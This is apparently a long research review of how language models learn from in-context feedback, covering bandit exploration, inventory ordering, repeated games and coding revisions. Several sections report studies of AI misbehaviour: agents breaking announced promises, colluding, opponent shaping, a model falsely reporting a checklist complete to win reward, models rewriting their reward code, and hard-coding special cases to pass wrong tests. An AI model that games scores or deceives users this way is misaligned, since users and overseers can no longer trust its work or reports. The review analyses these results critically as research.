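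A warning that names might mislead increased exploration slightly, and adding the instruction "Make sure to explore" increased it a lot. Both usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful. A preference based on general knowledge is often right, so suppressing it leads to worse choices in the cases where it would have helped.

### Good news and bad news

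Models may also weigh good and bad results differently. *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested this mainly with Claude 1.2, a model from 2023. Claude visited four imaginary casinos 24 times each, choosing between two slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. The researchers fitted the Rescorla–Wagner model to its choices and found a learning rate of 0.86 for results better than expected and 0.08 for results worse than expected.

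With those rates, a machine's estimated value rises from 25 cents to about 46 cents after one win, and takes eight losses in a row to fall back. People show a milder form of the same asymmetry. Seven other models, including GPT-4, also show the asymmetry.

The pattern changed when the prompt also reported what the other machine would have paid. For the machine it had not chosen, Claude learned more from bad results than from good ones. In both cases it gave more weight to evidence that its choice had been right. Seeing both results still reduced regret in the final round, from 0.07 to 0.02 per choice.

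In a third experiment, half of the visits in some casinos were described as someone else's. Claude learned equally from good and bad results on those visits, but still learned more from good results than bad ones on its own. We can't rely on this to correct a model's bias by presenting its history as another agent's work, though it might help, because the wrong answers in Nam and colleagues' experiments did about as much harm when they were attributed to the user.

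These learning rates describe the models' choices but don't show what computation produced them. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process could create the same pattern. For example, a habit of repeating the last choice would look much like indifference to losses. The asymmetry isn't necessarily a flaw, because small networks that the researchers trained only to maximise reward in these tasks also developed it, and they outperformed both Claude and people.

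### A bias that full feedback did not remove

Lock-in can't explain every bias that survives feedback. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) uses a classic inventory problem in which the feedback shows how every possible choice would have turned out. A seller orders stock before knowing the demand, and unsold units are worthless. Each unit sells for 12 francs and costs the seller either 3 or 9 francs. Demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300.

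When a unit costs 3 francs, ordering one more gains 9 if it sells and loses 3 if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering as long as the chance of a sale exceeds 25%. In general, the best order $q^*$ satisfies

$$P(\text{demand} \le q^*) = \frac{\text{price} - \text{cost}}{\text{price}},$$

which gives 225 units at a cost of 3 and 75 units at a cost of 9. People tend to order too close to the average demand of 150.

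GPT-4, GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model played 15 rounds under each condition. After each round, the prompt included the last order, the actual demand and the profit.

| Average order | Cost 3 (best: 225) | Cost 9 (best: 75) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| Llama 8B | 148 | 158 |
| People, in an experiment from 2000 | 177 | 134 |

At the higher cost, an order of 75 earns about 113 francs a round on average, while GPT-4's average order of 175 loses about 88. The average human order would still make a profit.

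Feedback didn't reliably shrink this bias. The researchers also tested bell-shaped and skewed demand. Over the 15 rounds, the distance from the best order grew in 10 of the 18 combinations of model, demand pattern and cost. The largest improvement was GPT-4's with skewed demand and the low cost, where its orders moved about 1.9 units closer to the best order per round. When demand was evenly spread and the cost was 9, GPT-4's orders moved about 0.8 units further away per round.

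The models responded to feedback, but unhelpfully. When demand was evenly spread and the last order had missed it by a wide margin, GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved the next order towards that demand 83% to 100% of the time, compared with 17% to 38% for people. The prompt had already stated the range of demand, so the latest figure gave no new information about the best order. The prompts showed only the previous round, so the models couldn't average over several. A fuller history might have reduced this tendency to follow the latest demand.

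In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues put the formula in the prompt. GPT-4o applied it almost at once and stayed near the best order. GPT-4 sometimes calculated the right answer and then adjusted it to reduce risk. When demand was evenly spread and the cost was 9, its error grew by 1.2 units per round. Llama often miscalculated. In a third experiment, they kept the formula in the prompt but had demand range from 901 to 1,200, so every order was profitable. GPT-4o's average orders were within about one unit of the best, GPT-4's were up to 14 units away, and Llama's were up to 123 away.

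A single correct rule helped GPT-4o more than 15 rounds of results did. These models are now old, and a current model would probably derive the formula without help. The experiment is still useful as an example of models drawing the wrong conclusion from complete and accurate feedback.

### Searching with a limited budget

Most real tasks have far more than two or three options, so an agent can't try them all. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces three search tasks with traps, which are mediocre solutions that are easy to find early. An agent is scored on the best solution it finds within a fixed number of queries.

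- **Hidden function.** The model picks points between 0 and 10 and sees the height of a curve there. The curve has seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak.
- **Tree.** The model reveals rewards node by node. Some branches pay well at first and then level off, while others start low and keep rising.
- **Hidden clauses.** The model sets 15 variables to true or false and sees how many of 120 conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition on four variables, so most of the score depends on getting all four right at once.

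The researchers compared the models with search programs a few lines long. For the hidden function, the program makes 80% of its queries at points spread across the range and the rest near the best point found. Qwen2.5-7B, whose failures they examined most closely, queried near the first hill it found. In other tasks, it followed one branch to its end or changed only a few variables at a time.

Splitting the 48 queries into four separate runs of 12 helped. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the score from a single run of 48 queries, as a share of the maximum, and the second is the best result from the four shorter runs.

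| Searcher | Hidden function | Tree | Hidden clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.96 | 0.45 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 → 0.91 | 0.64 → 0.91 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.76 |
| Simple program, one run | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

A single long run could have made all the queries that the four short ones made, so an ideal searcher would gain nothing from the split. The models gained because a fresh run has no record of the first hill and may start somewhere else. JafariRaviz and colleagues express the condition in terms of $q(x)$, the chance of success with budget $x$. Splitting into $p$ runs helps when

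$$1 - \big(1 - q(x/p)\big)^p > q(x).$$

Suppose an agent's success rate is proportional to the square root of its budget. If a full run succeeds 20% of the time, a quarter-length run succeeds 10% of the time, and four quarter-length runs succeed at least once 34% of the time. If a full run succeeds 95% of the time, four quarter-length runs succeed at least once 92% of the time. Splitting the budget into shorter runs is therefore better for agents that usually get stuck.

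The other remedy was to replace the transcript with a summary every few queries. The researchers tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, whose score on the hidden function rose from 0.33 to 0.62 with six summaries. The summaries contained no new results, but they listed the gaps between the points tried so far and included a question about whether the search was stuck. This did some of the model's planning for it, so the gain may come more from the list of gaps than from the shorter context.

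GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores may understate its ability. But more reasoning didn't help GPT-5 mini. In a single run at the medium setting, its score fell from 0.77 to 0.58 on the hidden function and from 0.64 to 0.54 on the tree.

### Hidden rules

*ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to discover how an environment works. In one of its four environments, the agent must turn on every light in a network where a switch may work only if certain other lights are on or off. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model tested, succeeded in 44% of attempts, compared with 82% for people. When the prompt stated the rules, the strongest models succeeded almost every time, so they could use the rules but often failed to find them.

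The researchers read 47 of Gemini's failed runs across the benchmark and recorded every type of failure they saw in each. In 38, the model explored too little and settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives. In 27, it gathered relevant evidence but didn't use it later. In 13, it repeated invalid actions after the environment had rejected them, and only two runs showed poor planning. The failure to use evidence may be partly due to the harness, which kept past actions and results in the context but dropped the model's earlier reasoning, so the model had to rebuild its hypotheses at every step.

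### Models from late 2026

Current models learn a good deal from repeated attempts. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with rules that contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times with frozen weights. On a normalised scale, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 and gained 23.0 points between its early and late episodes, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 56.1 and gained 23.8. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 gained 11.4 points when the prompt included full records of earlier episodes and lost 5.1 when the harness discarded them, so the learning came from the history.

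The agents still explored less than the best human players. In games that stayed the same between episodes, consecutive attempts had an average similarity of 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for the top three people. After a worse episode, those people set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, and agents did so 22% of the time. The comparison favours the people, because the researchers chose the three with the highest peak scores from 21 to 30 students per game, while the agents' figures pool strong and weak models. The best student in each game reached an average peak of 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Opus 5.5 and 81.8 for Opus 5 in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code.

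Lock-in also appears in individual runs. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, Opus 5 failed several times to make a more valuable gem, concluded that none existed and went back to the recipes it knew. In another run, a method that rewrites the agent's prompt after each episode turned one failed combination into a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. The summaries in *Failing to Explore* had the opposite effect because they kept every result and listed what had not been tried.

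Kimi K3 did better with full records of past episodes than with reflections or extracted rules. Opus 5 scored slightly higher on average with two methods that process the records than with the records alone, so the best format seems to depend on the model.

Li and colleagues also changed the characters or layout between episodes while keeping the rules. Opus 5's rate of improvement fell only from 4.1 to 3.5 points per episode, but Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 4.9 to 2.2. Some of the weaker agents had learned which position on a menu had worked and kept choosing that position after the menu changed.

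## What do models learn from other players in repeated games?

A negotiating partner or rival bidder adapts to earlier moves, so the payoff from a move depends partly on what came before it, and a model may have caused the behaviour it is learning about. A slot machine's odds don't depend on past play, so a model can learn an option's true value there by trying it often enough.

### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the payoffs in Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, with the row player's points first.

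| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Defect | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

In any single round, defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the partner does, but over many rounds it can earn less. Suppose the partner starts by cooperating and then copies the player's previous move, a strategy called tit for tat. Over ten rounds, always cooperating earns 80 points and always defecting earns 10 + 9 × 5 = 55.

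Regret doesn't measure this loss, because it is calculated with the partner's moves held fixed, and against any fixed sequence of moves, defecting scores higher than cooperating in every round. Multiplicative weights would therefore drift towards defection against tit for tat and lower its own score. Defection can be rational, though, if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so rational players defect there, and the same argument then applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

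The second game, the Battle of the Sexes, tests coordination. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet.

| | Other player picks football | Other player picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People often solve this game by taking turns, which gives each player an average of 8.5 points a round.

### How GPT-4 played

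Akata and colleagues had language models play each other in 1,224 ten-round games from six families of two-player games. The prompt listed the rules and all earlier rounds, and each model answered with a single token. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* compares five models, of which GPT-4 scored highest overall. GPT-4 earned 99% of the maximum in games where both players want the same outcome, 87% in the prisoner's dilemma family and 80% in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes.

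In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 started by cooperating, and it kept cooperating with a partner that always cooperated. Another partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the remaining nine. GPT-4 defected in all nine and finished with 90 points, while the partner got 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated in those nine rounds, it would have finished with 72 points and the partner with 82.

GPT-4 therefore earned more points by never forgiving. Its play looks more like lock-in, though. It wasn't simply maximising points, because it never defected against the partner that always cooperated, even though doing so would also have earned more points.

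Changing the order and names of the options made little difference to this behaviour. But GPT-4 cooperated again from round 3 when it was told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

GPT-4 more clearly failed to learn in the Battle of the Sexes. Its partner alternated between the two options, but GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time. It therefore scored zero in every second round and finished with 50 points, when taking turns would have earned 85. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next move, its predictions were correct from round 5, so it had recognised the pattern.

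The researchers then had GPT-4 predict the partner's move before choosing its own. With this prompt, it began alternating in round 5, and the players coordinated in 80% of rounds, up from 50%. In an experiment with 195 people, the same prompt improved coordination and raised people's scores in the Battle of the Sexes. It slightly increased joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't change scores there.

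### Other models and longer histories

GPT-4's refusal to forgive isn't typical of language models. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that small open-weight models generally cooperated more than people do. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models cooperated more than 80% of the time. Wording may also matter. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes testing this by keeping the payoffs fixed while varying the persona, framing and memory format.

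More recent models respond strongly to whether a game will continue. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. In the repeated versions, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the previous three rounds. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column simulates a population in which higher-scoring models become more common.

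| Setting | Average payoff | After selection for high scores |
|---|---|---|
| One round only | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partner each round, with the partner's record shown | 0.32 | not calculated |

Selection among models is a different process from learning within one, but it shows that the payoffs favour defection in a single round and cooperation when partners meet again.

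Showing models more past rounds can undo that cooperation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of seven open-weight models play four games for up to 500 rounds, varying how many past rounds the copies could see. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when shown the last two rounds, and in 21% when shown the last 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or above once the copies could see at least two rounds.

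The content of the history mattered more than its length. In another game, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all but the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. Reasoning often made the decline worse. In the game where reasoning reduced Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation most, the model always cooperated when it answered directly but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first. When reasoning, it sometimes cited the partner's past defections as grounds for defecting again. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reasoning protected models from their own arithmetic errors, but there the earlier answers were irrelevant to the next step. A partner's earlier moves are relevant, so a model has good reason to use them and more opportunity to give them too much weight.

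### Erasing the record of defections

Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) found that deleting parts of the game history did not restore cooperation. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, they tested whether a record of defections keeps a model defecting, using four OpenAI and Google models over 20 rounds. At round 14, they either removed the opponent's defections from the history or cut the history to the last three or seven rounds. Cooperation did not return when they left the history unchanged, either.

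| Change at round 14 | Cooperation before | Cooperation after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| Defections removed | 26.9% | 21.9% |
| Last three rounds kept | 24.9% | 20.5% |
| Last seven rounds kept | 25.5% | 18.4% |

Monoli and colleagues conclude that defection had become established by then and persisted after the evidence for it was erased. The experiment can't show this, because the opponent was a script that always defected, so continuing to defect was the right response. A model that cooperated again would have earned nothing for it. Cooperation also fell just as much when nothing was erased.

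The differences between conditions are probably noise. Half of the agents received no history, so erasing it could not have affected them, yet their cooperation still fell by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the condition.

The harness also left the models' written reflections in the context. When the history was erased, cooperation fell by 8.3 points in agents that wrote reflections and by 2.7 points in those that did not. Monoli and colleagues suggest that the reflections preserved the reasons for defecting after the history was gone. But the gap was similar when nothing was erased (7.8 against 2.9 points), so reflection seems to have made the decline steeper in both cases. A fair test of forgiveness would need a partner willing to cooperate again, and would have to erase the reflections along with the history.

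### Broken promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group, and then chose its actual move, so it could lie about what it would do. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others, and the harness added those ratings to the agent's next prompt.

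Broken announcements followed very different paths in different games. The figures below are for groups made up of a single model.

| Model and game | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, splitting a restaurant bill | 100% | 6% in the second round, then 12–28% |
| GPT-5.2, splitting a restaurant bill | 90–100% | 90–100% throughout |
| GPT-5.2, paying into a shared fund | 97–100% | 1% by the ninth |
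| GPT-5.2, waiting for a volunteer | 10% | 33–38% by the fifth |

The rules stayed the same in every round, so the first round gives a reasonable estimate of how each model behaves with no earlier rounds to learn from. Experience greatly reduced deception from its first-round level in some games but increased it in the volunteer game, where one agent has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 learned to let others volunteer once they had shown they would. It had privately planned few of its broken promises in this game, so it mostly changed its move after hearing the other agents' announcements. In the games with the most deception, by contrast, more than 90% of broken promises were privately planned.

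Agents can break fewer promises without getting better outcomes. In the restaurant game, the agents split the bill, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal, but all are better off if everyone orders a cheap one. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all of them began by announcing a cheap meal and ordering an expensive one. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced the expensive meal. They still ordered it every time and earned 2 points a round, but would have earned 3 if everyone had ordered cheaply. Feedback had corrected the lying but not the selfish choice. The agents earned 2 points whether or not they lied, so the payoffs alone can't explain the new honesty. The trust ratings may have encouraged it.

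A Llama 4 Maverick agent in the same game didn't learn to protect itself. It tended to order a cheap meal when the others said they would, and then shared the bill for the expensive meals they ordered instead. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 points a round while they averaged 2.62. The gap persisted for all ten rounds, even though the agent saw the result after each one.

### Steering another learner

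An opponent can exploit an agent that adapts predictably, as in the earlier swap regret example with the supplier. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained one language model to exploit another's learning. Both were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model. One was an ordinary learner, which updated its weights after every 20-round episode to increase its own score. The other, the shaper, updated its weights only after five episodes, so its training rewarded moves that changed the learner in ways that raised the shaper's score.

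| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper rewarded most for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper trained the learner to cooperate almost every time while the shaper itself defected. The learner earned less than the 1 point a round it could have guaranteed by always defecting, even though every payoff it learned from was accurate. The same technique helped both players in the stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. Ordinary learners mostly settled for hares, but those paired with a shaper hunted the stag.

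The shaper worked by influencing weight updates, so the results apply to agents that keep training on their interactions. An opponent could steer a frozen model only through its context, which this experiment did not test.

### Collusion that spreads or dies out

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that experience during deployment can override the alignment training meant to make a model behave as its designers want. In one of their tests, eight agents, all copies of Qwen3-8B, play a three-round game. In each round, every agent decides whether to collude. If enough of them do, everyone's capital grows by 20%. If too few do, those who tried lose 20% and the rest keep what they have. The agents see everyone's choices before the next round.

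The researchers first trained versions of the model not to collude, using DPO or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. When collusion required four agents, this training greatly reduced the initial rate of collusion. The last column is an added calculation of how often a group would reach four colluders if each agent independently chose to collude at that rate.

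| Model | Initial collusion rate | Chance of at least four colluders in eight |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 76.8% | 98% |
| DPO | 57.1% | 78% |
| GRPO | 35.7% | 31% |

Collusion in later rounds depended on whether early attempts succeeded. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged others to join, and collusion rose in the trained models too. In one GRPO group, where colluding meant sharing information, the number of colluders went from five to seven to eight. In round 2, agents that had called keeping the information the safest choice in round 1 cited the earlier success. When the game required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often almost to zero by the third round.

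The number of colluders needed mattered more than the size of the prize. When success required six colluders, collusion among the untrained agents rose only if success increased capital by 80%.

This may not have been misbehaviour. In the paper's sample prompt for this game, each agent chooses whether to invest in a shared public pool. The prompt doesn't mention collusion, and a successful investment harms nobody. The agents had been trained to avoid a choice that could benefit the whole group, then learned from experience to make it. The same dynamics could spread real price-fixing, but an agent might resist a choice that it recognised as harmful.

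Alignment training held up better in a second group test. Eight agents negotiated over a number, such as a city's night-time noise limit, with some assigned to push it up and the others to push it down. An agent broke its role if it proposed no change or a move in the wrong direction. Its score was positive if the number moved in the direction it had proposed and negative if the number moved the other way, so an agent on the smaller side could often score better by switching sides. Agents broke their roles most often in the most lopsided groups. Violations increased over six rounds for GPT-4.1-mini and for Qwen3-4B without added training, but stayed low throughout for Qwen3-4B trained with DPO to keep to its role.

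Across these games, agents often moved towards whatever had earned them higher payoffs. With the same models and training, experience discouraged collusion when it failed and spread it when it succeeded. The payoffs don't show which of these changes a designer would want. As exceptions to the pattern, GPT-4 kept refusing to take turns and Llama kept trusting the other diners, even though both did badly as a result.

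### Abandoning a useful tool

Han and colleagues also tested agents on their own. An agent could solve a mathematics problem by reasoning alone, which lost it 0.2 points, or by running Python code, which lost it 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agent first solved between zero and five easy problems, one per round, and saw its reward for each. It then faced one of 157 hard problems.

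| Model | Tool use on hard problems, no easy ones first | After five easy ones | Accuracy, no easy ones first | After five easy ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

The DPO and GRPO versions had received extra training to use the tool. In the GRPO version, tool use fell with every additional easy problem. Han and colleagues interpret this decline as rewarded experience overriding alignment.

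A simpler explanation is that the models overgeneralised. On easy problems, reasoning alone earned 1.0 point after costs and using the tool earned 0.5, so the models were right to skip it. But the history contained no hard problems to show where that lesson stops applying. Even without the extra training, Qwen3-4B used the tool less after easy problems, so the decline didn't depend on alignment training wearing off. The tool was also a way to get the right answer, so skipping it didn't mean breaking a safety rule for gain.

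The loss of tool use doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy either. When the number of easy problems rose from one to four, the GRPO version's tool use fell from 41.4% to 22.3%, but its accuracy stayed at 52.2%. The prompts with no easy problems also lacked the summary of past experience that the others included, which further weakens the comparison with them.

Whether abandoning the tool was a mistake depends on what the agents knew about the rewards. If a hard problem is worth 5 points, the tool is worth its extra cost when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. With that reward, the GRPO version's average reward after costs fell from 2.47 to 1.97. But the sample prompt in the paper offers only 1.2 points for a difficult olympiad problem. The tool would then have to raise the chance of a correct answer by 42 percentage points, and the average reward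 would have risen slightly, from 0.22 to 0.26. The agents were instructed to maximise their reward, so if they all saw the lower figure, they may have been following their instructions by using the tool less.

A test that separates overgeneralisation from eroded alignment would therefore have to tell the agent to put accuracy above cost. It could then vary the history and the final problem.

| Change to the test | If the model overgeneralised | If the trained preference for the tool eroded |
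|---|---|---|
| Label the final problem as hard and state that hard problems require the tool | Tool use returns | Tool use stays low |
| Add hard problems to the history on which the tool improves accuracy but lowers the reward | Tool use returns on hard problems | Tool use stays low |

Neither change would rule out the possibility that the model is just copying its earlier choices, since a model that has reasoned without the tool five times may do so again regardless of the rewards it earned. Deleting only the rewards from the history, as Kwon and colleagues did, would test for copying.

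## When does a score teach a model to satisfy the score instead of the task?

Suppose an agent has to fix a program, and one test still fails. It can repair the fault or add a line that returns the expected answer for that test. Either change raises the score by the same amount. If the test is wrong, only the second change raises the score, and the agent's history will show honest repairs failing one after another.

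An agent that takes the second option is reward hacking. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking when it arises from feedback in the model's input, with no change to the weights. A no-regret learner would drift towards gaming the score whenever gaming scores higher than honest work. A language model may not, because it may never come up with a way to game the score, or its training may stop it from using one.

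### Reflecting on a low reward

McKee-Reid and colleagues gave gpt-4o-mini a checklist task in which a user has already started an expensive training run and wants to know whether every item on the launch checklist was complete. The model was responsible for some of the items and had not done them. The reward is 1 if the model reports that everything is complete and −1 if it doesn't. After a low reward, the harness shows the model its score and prompts it to reflect on how to do better. The model then tries again with its earlier attempts and reflections in the context.

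The model gpt-4o-mini gamed this task in 2% of runs but in none of 10,000 single attempts. These figures can't be compared directly because the 2% is a cumulative rate. A run ends when the model first games the task, and the rate counts every run that has ended this way by a given attempt. The rate can't fall, and it tends to rise with more attempts even if the model learns nothing. For example, a model with a constant 30% chance of gaming the task on each attempt would have a cumulative rate of 66% after three attempts and 97% after ten.

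The highest cumulative rate among the four models tested was also 97%. Repetition alone can't explain it, because the models' rates started just above 0%, and a constant rate of 1% per attempt would give a cumulative rate of only about 10% after ten attempts. Repetition doesn't explain gpt-4o-mini's 2% either. Zero cases in 10,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, or 0.3% over ten attempts. The history therefore made gaming more likely. But the experiment had no condition in which models reflected without seeing a reward, so it doesn't show how much the score contributed.

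Honest work could not earn the reward, because the prompt indicated that it was too late to complete the missing items. A truthful model received −1 and another request to improve every time. The experiment therefore measures whether models will discover a lie when nothing else earns the reward, not how often they would lie if honest effort could earn it too.

The system prompt also said that the reward favoured honest behaviour and that the highest scores went to correct, helpful answers. A model that got a low score after a truthful report therefore had reason to think the report was wrong, and some models may have changed their answer out of confusion. In one published transcript, however, a model plans to deceive the user and then does so, but McKee-Reid and colleagues chose that transcript as an illustration, and they had already fine-tuned the model on two easier gaming tasks.

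Reflection also led gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini to game three other tasks, including one that rewarded high marks for a user's weak poems. It never led them to game the most serious task, in which the user asks a question that the available files can't answer and the model can earn a positive reward only by rewriting the code that calculates it. McKee-Reid and colleagues tested reflection on that task with only these two models, so the result is weak evidence of how reflection would affect stronger ones.

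The researchers also trained gpt-4o-mini on gamed attempts. They fine-tuned it on its successful attempts at one task, used the resulting model to generate attempts at a harder one, and repeated the process. When the model could reflect while generating these attempts, two of the three training runs produced models that occasionally rewrote their reward code on a single attempt. No model did so when the training data came from single attempts. However, two of the three single-attempt runs stopped early because they produced too few gamed examples, so reflection may have mattered mainly because it produced more of them.

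### A judge that shares the author's history

The researchers wrote the flawed reward in the checklist task, but a model can also produce a flawed score for its own work. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge. The author rewrote a college application essay, and the judge scored each version from 1 to 10 and suggested changes. The loop ran for five rounds, starting from 23 essays written by people. Three human raters scored each version with the same rubric, and no rater saw more than one version from the same series.

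With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human ratings, which stalled and fell in the last round. An identical judge that saw each version on its own gave scores close to the human ratings. The inflation appeared only when GPT-3.5 marked the essays as part of the conversation.

Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The judge's scores diverged from the human ratings when both roles saw one earlier round, and further when both saw three. When one role saw three and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant, so a longer context was not enough to cause the inflation.

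Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the judge and the author to misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly rewards. They did not test this mechanism directly. The judge might also have given higher marks because the author had followed its advice, but that could happen just as easily when the judge saw more of the history than the author did. With 23 essays per condition, the study could have missed a smaller gap.

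The inflation also depended on what the judge was scoring. Human ratings kept rising along with the judge's for grammar and punctuation, but for depth, detail and style they levelled off after the first revision or declined in later rounds. Grammar has fairly clear rules, as does the arithmetic in the Game of 24, where GPT-4.1's ratings of its own steps helped it find solutions. A model's score for its own work seems more useful when the model can check the work against a rule.

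### Stronger models as players and as judges

GPT-4 inflated its essay scores less than GPT-3.5, and human ratings rose for later versions of its essays. But in the checklist experiment, the stronger models gamed the checklist more often and needed fewer attempts to do so.

The difference probably comes from the source of the score. The checklist reward has a fixed flaw, so greater ability only helps a model find it. In the essay task, the same model writes the essay and scores it. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 makes the author better at finding the judge's flaws, but the judge also has fewer of them. A better author can also raise its score by writing a better essay, whereas no model could earn the checklist reward honestly, however skilled.

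If this explanation is right, a strong author should inflate its scores more than a weak author when both have the same weak judge. Pan and colleagues always used the same model as author and judge, so their results can't confirm this. The two tasks also differ because gaming the checklist requires the model to make a false statement to the user, which safety training should discourage, while an essay author can inflate its score just by doing what the judge asks.

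### Tests with swapped answers

A coding agent that follows an incorrect test can also produce a worse program without meaning to cheat. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *COBALT* with 184 programming problems. For each problem, they picked two tests with different expected outputs and swapped them, making both tests wrong. The model wrote a program, saw one test the program had failed, and revised the program up to eight times. A separate set of correct, hidden tests measured whether the program worked.

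The harness drew its feedback from only four tests per problem, and two of them were wrong, although the researchers describe this as a setting in which most tests are right. A correct program passes the two right tests and fails the two wrong ones. Since the harness shows only failed tests, a model that has written a correct program gets only false feedback until it changes the program.

The table shows the share of programs that were correct. The last two rows are for versions of Qwen3 8B that the researchers trained to revise code. They trained the version in the final row partly on examples with swapped tests.

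| Model | First program | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 73.4% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 59.7% | 55.3% | 55.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% | 34.2% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary training | 47.0% | 41.5% | 43.8% | 42.2% | 43.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, training with swapped tests | 47.7% | 50.6% | 51.4% | 51.8% | 51.1% | 50.5% |

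GPT-5's accuracy alternately fell and rose from one revision to the next. When it changed a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, the new program often failed a correct test. The next round of feedback showed that failure, and GPT-5 undid the change. It kept responding to the latest message without using the history to work out that the tests contradicted the problem. A harness that stopped after an odd number of revisions would have delivered noticeably worse programs than one that stopped after an even number.

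Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors accumulated instead. When the tests were incorrect, it lost almost 18 percentage points over eight revisions, although the same feedback process steadily improved its results on the original problems, which had correct tests.

### Drifting away from the problem

Chen and colleagues sorted the harmful revisions into three main types. In hard-coding, the model adds a special case for the wrong test. One program for identifying prime numbers gained a line that treats 0 as prime. In overfitted logic, the model infers a more general rule from the wrong test and writes it into the program, while still trying to solve the original problem. In semantic drift, the revised program solves a different problem.

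In one example of drift, the model had to write a program that finds the least a shopper can pay by stealing items while the checkout assistant is busy scanning others. In one test, scanning takes no time, so the shopper can't steal anything and must pay the full 111. The swapped version of that test expected 0. The model revised its program to let the shopper pay for nothing, and the program then returned 0 for every input.

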